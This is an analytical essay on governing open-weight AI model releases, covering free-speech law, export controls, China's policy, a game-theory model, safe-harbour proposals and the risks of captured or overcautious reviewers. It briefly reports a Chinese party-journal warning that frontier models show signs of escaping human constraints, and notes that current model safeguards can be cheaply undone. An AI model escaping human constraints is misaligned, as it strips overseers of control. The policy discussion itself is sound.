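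Researchers sometimes study weights to find out how a model works, as Andy Arditi and colleagues did when they studied how models refuse requests. This makes weights more like a scientific specimen than Rozenshtein suggests, but the case for protection would be clearer for a researcher sharing weights with other researchers than for a company posting them for customers.

The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that AI outputs aren't protected speech in themselves, because no protected speaker is communicating. But he thinks they can still get weaker protection, like that for loudspeakers and other tools people use to speak or listen.

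Even if model weights are speech, a restriction on publishing them could survive in court. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order forbidding a hacker magazine to post it. The court applied a more lenient test than strict scrutiny because the order was aimed at what the program did, not at any idea it expressed. The LessWrong post *The Open Weight Paradox* therefore goes too far when it says courts have consistently treated code as speech that triggers strict scrutiny. A government would probably argue that a restriction on a model that can break into computers is likewise aimed at what the model does. Copies of the DVD program stayed easy to find, however, so a restriction on weights could be upheld and still fail to stop them from spreading.

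Vagle proposes building free-speech protections into any licensing system, a precaution with little downside since nobody knows whether courts will treat model weights as speech. The protections would give developers a fairer process either way, and they would make the system more likely to survive if courts do decide that weights are speech.

The usual American standard for such protections comes from film censorship. In 1962 Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state admitted that the film would have passed. In 1965 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because a filmmaker whom the censors refused could wait far too long for a judge. It required three protections:

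- The censor, not the filmmaker, has to go to court and prove that the film may be banned.
- Any ban before the judge rules has to be short.
- The judge has to rule promptly.

A licensing body for model weights could follow the same procedure, and should also publish its criteria so that developers can predict the result. However, the judge may have to assess classified hacking tests within weeks. Judge Robert Warren faced a similar problem with the hydrogen bomb article in 1979, and his injunction failed for other reasons before a higher court could review his reasoning. Independent experts with security clearances could help, provided the developer can also question them.

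### Export controls after publication

American export rules can restrict a private transfer of weights, but they usually stop applying once the weights are public. Khawam argues that control then depends on choosing the right chokepoints. The table lists some candidate chokepoints and who would escape each one.

| Target | What a control could do | Who would escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished weights | Require a licence to send them abroad | A developer that is free to publish them instead |
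| Cloud companies | Make hosts check customers or drop a model | Anyone with their own hardware or a foreign host |
| AI chips | Slow the training of the next model | People using models that already exist |
| The model's developer | Cut off its suppliers, partners and customers | Anyone who gets a copy from somebody else |

Officials in Washington have given the last kind serious attention. SiliconANGLE reports that the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, which would effectively have stopped American companies from using their models without a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also said the White House could sanction Chinese developers of open-weight models.

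Sanctions would probably work on a bank or a large manufacturer, which has lawyers and a reputation to protect. They would do little to stop criminals, who already have the model file and won't apply for a licence to use it. Like the encryption export rules of the 1990s, sanctions would mostly affect people who weren't trying to evade them, and those people would lose the benefits of the model. Controls on chips and unpublished weights seem more promising because they take effect before the next model is released.

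### What China might do

A country that restricts its own developers gains little if another country allows the release of an equivalent model. Most of the best open models are Chinese, so much depends on what the Chinese government decides.

In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Some observers took this as a promise to keep publishing weights. Webster disagrees in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), because the same speech called for AI to stay secure and controllable and ended with a warning about loss of control. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

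The Chinese government could have stopped companies from publishing the weights of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so Webster infers that officials didn't consider these models an unacceptable risk. Open models benefit China by putting Chinese technology into products around the world, attracting investors and staff to start-ups that lack the chips to serve many customers themselves, and undercutting expensive American rivals.

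Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change this policy. Anyone who used a model to organise a protest would still have to reach people through networks that verify users' identities and monitor what they say. A threat to China's own computers is a more plausible trigger. Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models at hacking in the joint test, so officials may not have faced that decision yet.

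China has since shown signs of greater concern. On 3 November its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. The same month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. It is unclear whether the announcement or the essay will lead to limits on publishing model weights.

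### When two countries would both hold back

Suppose two countries have equally capable models, and publishing either one would do 5 units of harm to each country. A country that publishes alone gains 3 in sales and influence. If both publish, they split that gain and the harm is no greater. The table shows the result for one of them. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | The other holds back | The other publishes |
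|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | 0 | −5 |
| **It publishes** | −2 | −3.5 |

Each country does best by copying the other. If both expect restraint, neither has a reason to publish, so they mainly need to reassure each other. But if the gain from publishing alone is 6 instead of 3, a country that publishes gets 1 when the other holds back and −2 when the other also publishes. Both results are better than holding back, so both countries publish. Each ends up at −2, although each would have had 0 if neither had published. Reassurance isn't enough then, and someone has to change the payoffs, for example by threatening a penalty or offering something in return.

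The prospects for an agreement depend on whether each government expects a release to do it more harm than good. Every government clearly should expect that of a model that could help someone start a pandemic. But China probably gains more than it loses from the release of a model that is merely good at programming. A narrow agreement on the worst dangers is therefore more realistic than a general one about open weights.

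An agreement not to publish models would be easier to check than a nuclear treaty, because publication is visible without inspections. But a release could not be undone, and a developer could falsely claim that thieves had leaked the model. The two sides would also have to agree on which models are too dangerous to publish. An international body could help most with that, by running the same tests in both countries or checking that national institutes get the same results. Britain's AISI and the United States' CAISI already test models together, but the two countries trust each other far more than either trusts China.

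*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the United States needs strong open models before it can negotiate a treaty. If a treaty restricted only Chinese models, Beijing might see it as an attempt to cripple China's industry. Hedlin wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety, and to pay only on delivery. He also suggests sharing methods for making open models safer with China, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

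Sharing safety methods looks worthwhile whatever else happens, because it makes everyone's releases less dangerous. The payments are riskier because they would give American companies a large financial interest in publishing, and those companies would probably lobby against any later agreement to stop. Much would depend on the safety standard, and tests have shown that people can cheaply undo most current safeguards.

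### A safe harbour in return for open models

Leading American developers want Congress to protect them from antitrust lawsuits when they cooperate against threats such as the theft and copying of their models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that any company using this protection, known as a safe harbour, should in return have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

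The schedule is the best part of the idea. Most review systems leave a model closed until someone decides to release it, but this one would create an expectation of regular releases. It would also make it harder for companies to use security talks as cover for agreeing to keep everyone's weights closed. The government would probably face fewer free-speech objections because it would offer a benefit in return for releases instead of banning them.

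However, a company that would rather not publish has a reason to fail the evaluation, and could do so by leaving in a dangerous skill it might otherwise have removed. The evaluator would therefore need to be independent enough to resist companies that want to fail as well as those that want to pass. Companies could also decide that the protection isn't worth joining for, and the scheme would do nothing about a developer that publishes without joining.

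### Reviewers that serve someone else or never say yes

Any body that decides on releases will deal constantly with a few rich companies, and many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for them. The European rules require the Commission to consider an expert's contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This check is useful but may disqualify some of the most experienced testers. Paying evaluators from a public fund or a general levy would also help, because no company could then reward a favourable result with more work.

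Politicians can misuse a reviewer too. Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the US government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and threatens protected expression. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June action against Anthropic an arbitrary form of licensing. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make it harder for politicians to present a grudge as a security concern.

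Excessive caution may be a more common failing than corruption. A reviewer who approves a model that causes a disaster will get the blame, while hardly anyone will notice the research and protection lost when a safe model stays closed. The Supreme Court made this point in Freedman's case, writing that "the censor's business is to censor". Most of the Nth Country report, for example, is still secret after almost sixty years.

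Dividing the work among separate institutions would reduce all three problems. A technical institute could test the models and publish what it safely can. A security agency could contribute intelligence but would not control the result. A regulator would then decide by a fixed deadline, and a court would hear appeals. An expert board could review a sample of past decisions, including refusals. This arrangement would cost more and take longer than using a single agency, so it makes sense only for the few models that are much more capable than any that people can already download.

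Restrictions should also expire. For hacking, six months would be a reasonable first period, since open models have recently caught up in four to seven months. To keep a restriction after that, the regulator would have to show that the capability was still dangerous and still scarce.

It is harder to decide what should happen if the regulator misses its deadline. The film rule implies that silence should mean permission. That suits films, but weights can't be recalled, and an understaffed office could let a very dangerous model through by accident. One answer is to let the developer extend access to the next tier of users, such as vetted researchers, when the deadline passes, but to allow publication only after a decision, which the developer could sue to get. American judges might not accept this if they treat weights as speech. They would be more likely to accept a rule that covered only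 models that had already failed a dangerous-capability test.

If such a body blocks a model's release and a foreign company later publishes an equivalent one, researchers can watch what happens to judge whether the body was too cautious. A year with little misuse would suggest that the refusal did more harm than good, at least for dangers like hacking that show up quickly. It would be much weaker evidence about pandemics, because almost everyone expects a year to pass without one anyway.
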